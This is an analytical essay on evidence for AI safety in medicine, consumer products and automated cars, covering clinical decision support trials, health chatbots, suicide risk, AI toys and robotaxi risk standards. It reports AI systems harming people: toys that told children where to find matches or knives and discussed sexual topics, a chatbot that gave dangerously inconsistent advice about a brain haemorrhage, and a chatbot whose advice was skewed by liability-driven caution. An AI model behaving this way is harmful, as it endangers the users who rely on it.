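*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., 2026) reports a trial designed to measure patients' health, which began at Penda four days after the first study ended. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned their 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Kenyan family physicians, who didn't know which group a patient was in, then decided whether the treatment had failed. Failure included a return visit with the same symptoms, a need for emergency care, a missed diagnosis and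 death.

| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January to April 2025 | April to July 2025 |
| Tool | AI Consult 2, on GPT-4o | AI Consult 2.0, on GPT-4o (May 2025 release) |
| Random assignment | 106 clinicians, split within each clinic | 103 clinicians |
| Encouragement to use the tool | Coaching, feedback and recognition | No extra incentives |
| Main outcome | Errors that physicians found in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
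| Main result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | No significant difference |
| Funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians did not (2.0%). The tool may not explain the slightly higher failure rate, because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 of 675 patients saw a clinician without AI, while at Zimmerman 1,088 of 1,489 saw one with it. If treatment failed more often at clinics like Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to AI, the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it is.

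After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failures were rare, the trial's best estimate is that the tool reduced them by about 23%, which is larger than the reduction in rated errors. Failures were estimated to be less common with the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but the overall reduction could be due to chance.

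Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool "was safe but did not reduce treatment failure". Both claims are too strong. The interval for treatment failure runs from 0.55 to 1.08, which is compatible with a useful reduction. As for safety, 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went to hospital. The adjusted interval for those events runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool might prevent most of them or nearly double them. Elsewhere in the paper, Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial can't show the two groups were equally safe.

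The trial's result for treatment failure would have passed MASAI's non-inferiority test by more than MASAI's own result did, because 1.08 is further below the 1.20 margin than 1.18 is. But the Kenyan researchers set no margin in advance, and choosing one after seeing the result proves little.

### Why fewer errors might not mean fewer failures

The two studies used nearly the same software in nearly the same clinics, so a change of version is unlikely to explain why only one found a clear benefit.

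The simplest explanation is that the trial was too small. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. If the tool cut failures by 13%, in line with the drop in treatment errors, the rate would fall only to 1.74%. A trial of this size would have about an 11% chance of finding a significant difference, and a trial with a good chance would need about 130,000 patients. Tracking deaths and hospital stays would also require more than 100,000 patients, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

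Rated errors may also be a poor surrogate for harm. Raters found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but treatment failed in only one visit in 50, so most errors did no visible harm within two weeks. Suppose 1,000 visits contain 500 errors, 20 of which lead to treatment failure. A tool that prevents 65 errors at random would prevent two or three failures. A tool that prevents the same number of errors may prevent no failures if those errors are mostly trivial, and could prevent ten or more if they include the most dangerous ones.

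Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out that many of Penda's patients have illnesses that clear up whatever the clinician does. Some mistakes also take years to cause harm. A patient with untreated high blood pressure, for example, will usually feel no different after 14 days.

Another possibility is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. A clinician who asks the same questions as before but writes down more of the answers will get better ratings. Errors in recording the patient's history and examination fell by 32%, the largest improvement in the 2025 study. In the trial, too, expert reviewers gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians with AI, but prescribing did not clearly improve. Among feverish patients, 42% of those in the AI group got appropriate antibiotic treatment (including none where none was needed), compared with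 46% of the others. That comparison included only 315 patients, so it could have missed a real change.

Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. Reviewers examined 1,000 of the trial's red warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed 20%, partly followed 57% and disregarded the rest. They had also ignored much of the advice in the first month of the 2025 study, when treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. The larger reduction of 13% came after Penda began coaching clinicians and showing them how they ranked against their colleagues, so it is the combined effect of the tool and the coaching.

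Finally, the clinicians without AI may have been unusually good. Penda already audited its clinicians' work and gave them feedback, which left less to improve. Some of the trial's clinicians had probably also used AI Consult in the earlier study, in which clinicians with the tool gradually triggered fewer red warnings at the start of their visits. Any who were then randomly assigned to the control group would have kept what they had learned, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

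These explanations are compatible, and the trial can't show how much each one contributed. The trial didn't refute the 2025 study, but it gives hospitals no good reason to assume that a 13% drop in rated errors means a 13% drop in harm.

### Written notes and real patients in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether reviewers of written notes can tell good care from bad. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment. Later the physician compared the health worker's original and revised plans without being told which was which. Both plans were for the same patient, so differences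 between patients couldn't distort the comparison.

After receiving the AI's advice, the health workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they said it had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. But the physicians who had seen the patients found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the advice lowered that share by only 0.9 percentage points (95% interval from a 4-point reduction to a 2-point increase). This estimate is precise enough to rule out a large improvement. The revised plans omitted slightly fewer necessary medicines but included more useless tests.

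Three academic physicians reviewed the written notes for 59 of the patients. They preferred the AI-assisted plans, finding errors in about 48% of them, compared with 63% of the originals. For the same patients, the physicians on site found a smaller drop in errors, from 93% to 90%. The sample is small, and it is far from typical because the researchers picked patients whose original plans seemed especially harmful or whose plans had changed a lot in quality. Chance may account for part of the disagreement between the two groups of physicians.

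Much of the disagreement between the academic reviewers and the on-site physicians seemed to concern patients with high blood pressure. The AI prompted health workers to treat it, and the reviewers gave the workers more credit for this than the physicians did. The reviewers may have had a better grasp of long-term risks. Or the physicians, who had met the patients, may have known that the patients had come about something else and were unlikely to keep taking the pills. If the reviewers were right, the AI did more good than the on-site ratings suggest.

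As a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion, the researchers ran laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections on patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not the health worker had asked for a test. After the AI's advice, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. They added 27 anaemia tests and 15 urine tests, and only one of each was positive. The share of patients who would have got the wrong treatment for these conditions barely changed.

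A reviewer who reads only the notes can't see what the health worker failed to notice. If she never asked about a cough, the notes won't mention one, and a plan that ignores it will look sensible. The AI has the same problem because it reads the same notes. When Abaluck and colleagues gave it the physicians' descriptions of the patients instead, its advice on laboratory tests improved, but it still made many suggestions that would have moved the plans further from the physicians' own.

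The health workers did little to filter out bad advice. Of the AI's suggested changes, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of the changes the health workers adopted. Their final say was a weak safeguard because they accepted good and bad suggestions at nearly the same rate.

The Nigerian study also has a large gap, because the health workers' plans never affected anyone's treatment. It measured what physicians thought would happen to patients rather than what did happen. Like the Kenyan studies, it tested an AI model that newer ones have surpassed. A stronger model would probably give better advice, but clinicians may not make good use of it. Sánchez describes a trial with written cases in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic reasoning. Physicians who could consult it scored 76%, hardly better than the 74% scored by those who couldn't.

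### Losing skills

The clinicians compared in all these studies had learned their skills without AI. If relying on the tool gradually weakens those skills, the harm may appear only after a trial has ended, when the tool fails or a doctor moves to a hospital without it.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors using the software found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it.

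In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors in Polish clinics performed without such software after they had begun using it. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards when working without it. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this drop. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times as high as before (0.53 to 0.89).

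This before-and-after study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI, so other changes at the same time, such as in the doctors' workload or the patients' reasons for coming, could have caused some of the drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

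A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The odds ratio, not adjusted for differences between patients, was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), so a modest loss is still possible. Less experienced doctors found more growths while they had the AI, and their rate afterwards was not significantly different from their original rate.

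Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it for others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it completely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it, so perhaps they never depended on it.

If the loss is real, it can make an AI tool look better than it is. Suppose that doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before they start using the AI. After a year of using it, they find them in 30% of patients with the AI and 22% without it. A trial would then measure an improvement of eight percentage points, even though the detection rate with the AI is only two points higher than the original rate. The hospital's overall detection rate would exceed 28% only if doctors used the AI in more than three quarters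 of colonoscopies, and would fall below 28% if they used it in fewer.

The effect on skill may depend on how a tool works. Colonoscopy software points out growths while the doctor is still looking, but AI Consult comments after the clinician has written something down. At Penda, the share of visits that began with a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and stayed roughly level among those without it. This suggests that clinicians with the tool were learning from the warnings, although they may partly have learned what to write to avoid them.

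Trainees who use AI from the start could be affected more than these clinicians, because they may never acquire the skill. A hospital could measure the effect on skill by having its doctors do a random sample of procedures without AI every year and comparing the results with those from before the hospital adopted AI. If the AI helps, though, the patients in that sample would get worse care.

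## Chatbots and household products

When a medical AI tool gives bad advice, a clinician can overrule it before it reaches the patient. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain at home usually has no clinician to check the answer. But that person might otherwise have trusted a bad website or ignored the pain, so the chatbot could be the safer choice. There is much less evidence on this comparison than on driverless taxis or breast screening, and even less on AI ovens, rings and toys.

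### Products with many uses

A driverless taxi mostly replaces other ways of making the same trip, but a chatbot may draft a letter, explain a rash and keep a lonely person company. Each use has its own risks and alternatives, so no single baseline fits the whole product. Suppose a chatbot has 1 million users, who come to serious harm at these invented yearly rates.

| Use | What people would otherwise have turned to | Users | Harms per 10,000 users with the chatbot | Harms per 10,000 users with the alternative |
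|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice | Search engine | 600,000 | 5 | 6 |
| Health advice | Nurse or doctor | 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| Company | Friend | 100,000 | 8 | 6 |
| Company | Nothing | 200,000 | 8 | 9 |

The chatbot's users suffer 590 serious harms a year and would have suffered 620 if they had used the alternatives, a rate ratio of 0.95. If 100,000 of the people in the first row would instead have asked a nurse or doctor, the alternatives would have led to 580 harms, and the ratio would rise to 1.02.

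Many people use a chatbot alongside the older product. *Laypeople's use of and attitudes toward large language models and search engines* surveyed 2,002 people in the United States, of whom 1,913 used search engines for health questions and 642 used language models. Only 89 didn't use a search engine, so at least 553 of the 642 language model users (86%) used both. For them, the relevant comparison is between searching with a chatbot's help and searching without it.

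### The Oxford trial

The clearest test of chatbots against the sources people already use is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Oxford. Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults living in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

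Participants imagined being the patient in one or two of the scenarios. They named possible conditions and chose one of five responses, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to get help from one of three chatbots or to use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. The researchers collected 600 answers from each of the four groups. They also gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots.

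| Chatbot | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the right response when tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the chatbots alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. These people did significantly worse than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). This implies that about 47% of the control group's answers included one. Bean and colleagues' summary that chatbot users did "no better than the control group" understates the difference.

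The choice of response matters more for safety, because a person can go to hospital in time without knowing what is wrong. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right response, and about 43% of all answers were right. A trial of this size could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was, which is usually more dangerous than overestimating it.

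In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant left important details out of the first message, and the participant added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were barely better than chance at picking the right ones. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the same brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, and the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

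The trial may be a little unfair to chatbots. People in the control group could choose a method they knew, while the others had to use the chatbot they were given. The illnesses were also imaginary, and people in real pain might describe their symptoms either more or less carefully. Naming a condition is a surrogate outcome, since the trial couldn't measure whether anyone's health got better or worse.

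Researchers studying misuse have used a similar baseline. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices attempt a core set of laboratory tasks with either AI help or only internet access. The AI made no significant difference. Such a trial measures marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds beyond that of internet access. Newer models could produce a different result. A control group without AI is getting harder to arrange, since search engines now often show AI-written answers above their links.

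### Newer chatbots

The models in the Oxford trial are now old. According to The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), OpenAI said it had retired the model version the researchers tested and that newer ones were better. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, the Oxford researchers reply that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

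More medical knowledge alone would not have helped the Oxford participants much, because the old models could already identify a relevant condition 95% of the time. Participants named a relevant condition about half as often as their chatbot mentioned one. If a better chatbot asked the right questions and mentioned a relevant condition in 95% of conversations, but users still repeated only half of its correct suggestions, about 47% of them would name one, no better than the control group. To improve on that, the chatbot would also have to state its conclusion more clearly, which newer models may well do.

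Testing new models without people is quicker but can give wrong results. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, nearly twice as often as real people. The simulation also failed to predict which scenarios real people would find hard. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), which studied newer models, also without human participants, finds that the number of mistakes depends partly on how the test is set up.

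No published trial seems to have repeated the Oxford comparison with a current model. A larger trial in China asked 6,360 people to judge a written case, look it up with either the DeepSeek chatbot or a search engine, and then judge it again. Comparing each person's two answers helps separate the tool's effect from what the person already knew. The trial finished in July 2025, according to a copy of its registry entry on Syfrah (2025), but the entry gives no results.

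Google published two studies in October 2026, neither of which had a baseline without AI. The first, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Barr, 2026), randomly assigned 802 American adults to prepare for a doctor's appointment with either a specially designed chatbot or a plain one built on the same model. The special design helped people prepare better, but the study can't show whether either chatbot was better than pen and paper. Clinicians' ratings of the conversations didn't correlate significantly with participants' own ratings, so at least one of the two would be a poor surrogate for any benefit to health.

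In the second study, a Google chatbot called AMIE took medical histories from 98 patients at one hospital while physicians watched. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, but corrected or added to as many as six. By the rule of three, 98 conversations without a safety stop are consistent with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. The study had no comparison group, so it can't establish the comparative claim in the title of Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026).

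The best evidence on real patients comes from an experiment covering more than 10,000 visits to a large public hospital in China. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered some patients a chatbot before their appointments. Among patients of the same doctors, the offer reduced the share who got a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share who had diagnostic tests by 2.7 points, from 23%.

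Only 17% of the patients who were offered the chatbot used it. If the offer affected only those patients, dividing its overall effect by 0.17 gives the effect on them, which is 27 fewer prescriptions and 16 more visits with tests per 100 users. These changes match the advice of the chatbot, which attached warnings to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. The researchers attribute this to developers' fear of being sued, since a company is more likely to get into trouble over a drug its chatbot recommended than over an unnecessary test.

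Fewer prescriptions may have been good for patients, because doctors there are known to overprescribe antibiotics and some other medicines. But some patients may have missed a drug they needed. The researchers found no sign of worse health in the short term, and patients offered the chatbot were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, though the difference was only marginally significant. These patients also reported being less satisfied and less willing to follow their doctor's advice, so some may have gone to another hospital instead.

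Companies could compare a chatbot with their own older products more often than they do. The health website Symptomate lets visitors choose between a traditional questionnaire and a chatbot. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analyses 116,890 completed uses of the two versions in 2025. But people who prefer a chatbot may have different illnesses from people who prefer a questionnaire, and the records don't show whether visitors did what they said they planned to do. Assigning visitors to a version at random and asking them a month later what happened would fix much of both problems.

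### Mental health and suicide risk

Chatbots already give emotional support to millions of people, including people in crisis, without the clinical validation this role requires (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026). *AI and Suicide Prevention*, their primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, cites data suggesting that up to one in eight American adolescents have turned to chatbots for this kind of help. Researchers have measured several aspects of this use, but not whether it makes people safer.

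Researchers have measured how chatbots answer test questions. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), for example, tests whether chatbots recognise a psychiatric emergency from a single message. Such tests can expose dangerous answers before anyone relies on them. But Saltz and Leibowicz point out that people can move towards a crisis and back within one conversation. The strongest predictor of suicide is a person's past behaviour, which a chatbot usually doesn't know about. A good answer to one message is therefore weak evidence of how months of use affect a person.

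Surveys can measure how many people use chatbots for support and whether they feel better afterwards, but not how those people would have felt if they had called a friend or gone to bed instead.

Families and survivors have alleged that chatbots contributed to particular suicides. The conversations in such cases can reveal failures that a company should fix at once, whatever the overall rate of harm. But the number of cases can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the risk of suicide. Suppose that 50 million Americans use a chatbot and that it has no effect on suicide. At the national rate of roughly 14 deaths per 100,000 people a year, about 7,000 of them would die by suicide each year, some after talking to the chatbot about their distress. If the chatbot prevented a tenth of these deaths, the number would be 6,300, and if it added a tenth, the number would be 7,700. News reports would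 probably look much the same in all three situations, especially since prevented deaths don't appear in the news.

Trials of purpose-built therapy chatbots provide better evidence, but about different products. In a 2025 trial in *NEJM AI*, Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with mental health symptoms to a chatbot called Therabot or to a waiting list. Symptoms of depression and anxiety fell more in the Therabot group. The trial compared Therabot with almost no treatment, so it doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist. It was also far too small to measure an effect on suicide, and its result doesn't apply to a general-purpose chatbot that somebody uses alone.

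Nobody seems to have published a comparison of suicide or serious self-harm rates between users of a general-purpose chatbot and similar people who don't use it. Simply comparing users with non-users would be misleading because people who confide in a chatbot may already be lonelier or more distressed. The chatbot could then look dangerous even if it helped them.

### A study that could measure the effect

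A health service with a long waiting list for therapy could run a fairer comparison. It would offer a chatbot to a randomly chosen half of the patients who consented to take part while they waited. Everyone would keep their usual care, including crisis lines and emergency appointments. After a year, researchers would use hospital and death records to count suicides and hospital treatment for self-harm in both groups. The chatbot group would include everyone who was offered the chatbot, whether or not they used it, because people who stop using it may differ from those who continue.

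The main practical difficulty is the number of people a trial would need. At the American suicide rate, it would take about 2.5 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in one year. If hospital treatment for self-harm were ten times as common as suicide, a trial that counted it would need about 250,000 per group. If only 17% of people took up the offer, as in the Chinese hospital, the overall effect would be smaller and that trial would need more than 9 million per group.

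Enrolling only people at high risk would make the trial much smaller. Saltz and Leibowicz quote an estimate by Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, that three or four in every hundred people at high risk die by suicide within a couple of years. At that rate, about 10,000 people in each group would be enough. But an unproven chatbot could harm these people most, so an ethics board would rightly want strong evidence from safer studies first.

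Researchers would also have an ethical duty to step in if they read a conversation that showed someone in danger. The trial would then measure the chatbot together with its human monitors, a safer combination than most users have. If the researchers didn't read the conversations, they would miss chances to save lives. They also couldn't deny crisis help to the control group or stop its members from using chatbots on their own phones, and both would narrow the gap between the groups. Consent is even harder for teenagers, who are among the people of most concern.

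Companies could more easily test a narrower question, whether a new safeguard makes a chatbot safer than its previous version, by giving the safeguard to a random half of their users. This would not show whether people are safer with the chatbot than without one. Companies have enough users for such a trial, since OpenAI reports that about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week (cited by Chen and colleagues). They would still need users' consent to link accounts with medical records, or they would have to rely on surrogate outcomes such as whether a user contacts a crisis line.

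Any such study also has to consider how human help works in practice. Saltz and Leibowicz describe people who avoid crisis lines because they fear the police or being held in hospital against their will. A chatbot might persuade some of them to accept help. It might also do harm if it is too cautious, for example by ending a conversation and leaving a person alone in a crisis.

### Household goods and wearables

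Hospitals and fire services already record injuries from ordinary household products, so safety comparisons should be easier than for chatbots, but hardly any exist. The product safety regulator, OPSS (2024), commissioned the main British review from a research company. It used published material rather than new tests or injury records, and it left out vehicles, medicines and food.

The report lists several ways AI might make products safer. A washing machine could detect a failing part and arrange a repair before it caused an accident. Smart glasses could warn a driver about a cyclist or notice that the driver was tired. These are design claims, and the report gives no injury rates to support them. Its source for the road safety benefits of smart glasses is a transport company. The report also notes that the glasses might distract drivers, but has no data showing which effect is larger.

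Evidence of harm is just as scarce. The report's search of an international database of AI incidents in the news found only four British entries under consumer products between December 2017 and June 2024. None involved a household appliance. One was about AI-generated pictures of the most beautiful man and woman in the country, and another was about bots that bought up popular toys. Worldwide, 167 of 11,536 entries were in this category.

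The report concludes that potential harms remain greater than actual ones, but a safer conclusion is that nobody has looked for actual harms in the right place. A newspaper is unlikely to cover a kitchen fire just because the oven contained AI, and the fire service may not know that it did. OPSS's *AI's Evolving Role in Product Safety* (2025), the regulator's own summary, also describes evidence of physical harm as limited but reports growing evidence of other harms, such as loss of privacy.

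Figures on use are missing too, because AI products are usually grouped in market data with products that merely connect to the internet, under the label "smart". In 2023, only 8% of British consumers said they had a smart washing machine, and 4% a smart oven or hob. There may therefore be few reported accidents simply because few of these products are in use.

Smart ovens are rare, but there could still be enough of them for a good comparison. If 4% of Britain's roughly 28 million households have one, there are more than 1 million in use. Suppose that ordinary ovens start 20 serious fires a year per 100,000 ovens. A million equally safe smart ovens would start about 200 a year. If they were half as risky, they would start about 100, and the difference would be obvious within a year. Fire services would need to record the oven's model, and manufacturers would need to say which models used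 AI and how many they had sold. Researchers should then compare smart ovens with ordinary ovens of the same age and price.

Safety comparisons should also include hazards that an ordinary product doesn't have. The report describes a cleaning robot that might not behave safely near open stairs because it was trained in rooms without them, and an oven that a hacker turns on while its owner is out.

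Wearables that give health advice combine the problems of appliances and chatbots. The maker of the Oura Ring, which tracks sleep and heart rate, had sold more than 2.5 million rings by 2024 and added a chatbot that advises the wearer. The OPSS report found no specific studies of the AI in this ring or similar devices. The maker could offer the chatbot's advice to a random half of new customers with the same model of ring, then compare their health with the other half's a year later.

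### AI toys

The OPSS report mentions a plush toy that the company Curio developed with OpenAI in 2023. The toy talks with children, learns their personalities and can give parents a transcript. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the American consumer group US PIRG Education Fund tested several such toys and found that some would tell a child where to find matches or knives, or discuss sexual topics at length.

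An ordinary teddy bear can't have a harmful conversation with a child, so an AI toy can at best match it on that measure. No published study seems to have compared injuries or distress among children with AI toys and children with ordinary ones. The fairest test would give similar families the same toy, with the AI switched on for some and off for others. The result would still depend on what the talking toy replaced, which might be an hour of television or an hour with a parent.

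Regulators can act on the worst cases before that study is done. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behaviour in children, even if the toys are safe in other ways.

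## When lower total harm is not enough

Some researchers want regulators to refuse to accept certain kinds of harm from automated cars even if the cars reduce total harm, much as the EU bans toys that encourage dangerous behaviour. The main objection is that every extra condition may delay a product that would save lives.

### The cost of waiting

The demand for a positive risk balance comes from *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the report of a commission appointed by Germany's transport minister. A former constitutional judge chaired the commission, whose members included a Catholic bishop, two car company executives and a consumer advocate. The commission requires automated cars to cause less harm than human driving. Under its third rule, "technologically unavoidable residual risks" are no reason to keep the cars off the road if the overall balance is positive.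 The commission thought society might have a duty to introduce such cars, but it opposed forcing people to use them.

About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If automated cars did all the driving and were 10% safer than people, each year spent waiting for better automated cars would lead to about 4,000 more deaths.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a simple way to estimate this harm over decades. The user chooses how quickly people adopt automated cars, how safe the cars are at first and later, whether old ones can be upgraded, how much extra driving they cause, and how driving and road safety would change without them. The model calculates deaths each year with and without automated cars, but it doesn't predict any of the inputs.

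RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents two of the 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined.

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Year the cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Year they become nearly perfect (about 90% safer) | 2035 | 2040 |
| Year they do 80% of American driving | 2060 | 2070 |
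| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early introduction saves 520,000 more lives, mostly because the cars are on the road for 20 more years. The two scenarios are much closer per year on sale, at about 22,000 and 19,000 lives saved. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in every scenario, and in the short term in "nearly all conditions", according to the RAND report, as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

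These results depend on the assumption that cars improve mainly by driving a lot on public roads. If companies could make them nearly perfect without selling many, a strict standard would cause little delay and few additional deaths. Waymo came close to doing this, which Kalra and Groves had considered implausible. Over its first 7.1 million driverless miles, a tiny distance compared with national mileage, its cars had about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A rule requiring a 75% improvement might not have delayed Waymo much, although nobody could have confirmed the improvement without letting the cars drive. The rule could cause a longer delay for a company that relied on its customers' driving to improve its software.

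Kalra herself didn't conclude that a 10% improvement is enough. She warned that a backlash after one bad crash could halt the whole industry, and thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (RAND discloses that her spouse was president of a company developing automated vehicles, and says that he had no influence on the research.)

### Koopman and Widen's other conditions

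Koopman and Widen agree that automated cars should have a positive risk balance, but they add several conditions, including that the cars must not shift harm onto vulnerable people such as children, pedestrians or road workers. They cite the European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, which similarly recommends that no category of road user should face more risk, even if total harm falls. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines robotaxis that never kill their affluent passengers but triple the risk to pedestrians. Cars killed 7,522 American pedestrians in 2022, so tripling the risk would mean about 22,600 deaths a year. If nobody else died on the roads, total deaths would still fall by more than 40%, but people who couldn't afford the rides would face more risk while passengers became safer.

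Another condition concerns negligence. Suppose an automated car runs a red light and kills someone on a crossing while its owner sleeps. A human driver who did this would be guilty even after 40 years of perfect driving, and Koopman and Widen see no reason to excuse a computer because it is safe on average. This is a strong argument for compensating the victim's family, but a weaker one for taking the whole fleet off the road, since a court that convicts one driver doesn't ban the others.

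The same software drives every car in a self-driving fleet, so the fleet resembles one driver with enormous mileage. Koopman would rule out any behaviour for which a human driver could lose their licence. He acknowledges that it is hard to decide how to count violations across so many cars. Running five red lights in 50,000 miles would be a terrible record for a person, while running five in 50 million miles might be better than almost anyone's.

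Koopman and Widen also want companies to reduce each avoidable hazard as far as is reasonable, whatever the overall crash rate. American regulators already work roughly this way, because a recall usually targets a specific defect. But this approach could miss a fleet like one Koopman describes, which drives like an average 18-year-old. It would crash more often than most people do, but might have no particular fault to recall. Regulators therefore need to look at both specific faults and overall crash rates.

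Their next condition is that companies follow the car industry's own safety standards. Under these standards, engineers search for hazards systematically and plan for known dangers such as common-cause failures. Koopman and Widen note that American carmakers, unlike companies in other life-critical industries, have never had to follow their own standards before selling a product. Following a standard doesn't guarantee that a car is safe, but it provides some evidence of safety before the fleet has driven enough for anyone to measure its death rate.

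Finally, Koopman and Widen ask who bears the risks and the blame. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was not watching the road. Investigators also found serious failings in the company's safety culture, but only the driver was criminally charged and given probation. Koopman and Widen object to using test drivers to shield companies in this way. They also ask whether companies should test in poor neighbourhoods, where courts might award injured residents less money.

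### If every victim were a child

In a hypothetical example from Koopman and Widen, automated cars halve total deaths, but everyone they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. Suppose 25 million children ride school buses, and 10 of the 40,000 people now killed on the roads each year are children at bus stops. With the automated cars, 20,000 children would die at bus stops each year. A child's yearly risk of dying there would rise from 1 in 2.5 million to 1 in 1,250, about seven times the average American's current risk of dying on the road.

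Almost everyone would reject these cars, but the example doesn't prove that total harm is the wrong measure. The cars kill nobody except at school buses, so people could drive while the buses run and let the cars drive the rest of the time. If 15% of today's deaths happen while the buses run, total deaths would fall to about 6,000. Someone who cared only about the total would therefore also refuse to let the cars drive all day.

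The example also combines several objections, since the victims are young, the risk falls entirely on them, and the deaths are avoidable. To separate them, suppose instead that the cars halve the risk for every group of road users, so that the objection about moving harm onto vulnerable people disappears. The German commission gives a reason to accept this change. It argues that programming a car to minimise casualties could be justified if this reduced everyone's risk equally, because it would have been in the interest of even those who later died. It compares this to vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. But it refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several others.

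Whether every group is safer depends on how finely people are grouped. Children's road deaths might fall from 1,000 to 500 while deaths at school buses rise from 10 to 30. Most children would be safer, but a child who takes the bus every day and rarely goes near other traffic might not be.

A company whose self-driving cars have halved road deaths still has no excuse for causing another 1,000 deaths that a cheap repair would prevent. The German commission's third rule excuses only unavoidable risks. Avoidable deaths are a reason to make the repair quickly, but a reason to stop the cars in the meantime only if they would do more harm than the human drivers who would replace them.

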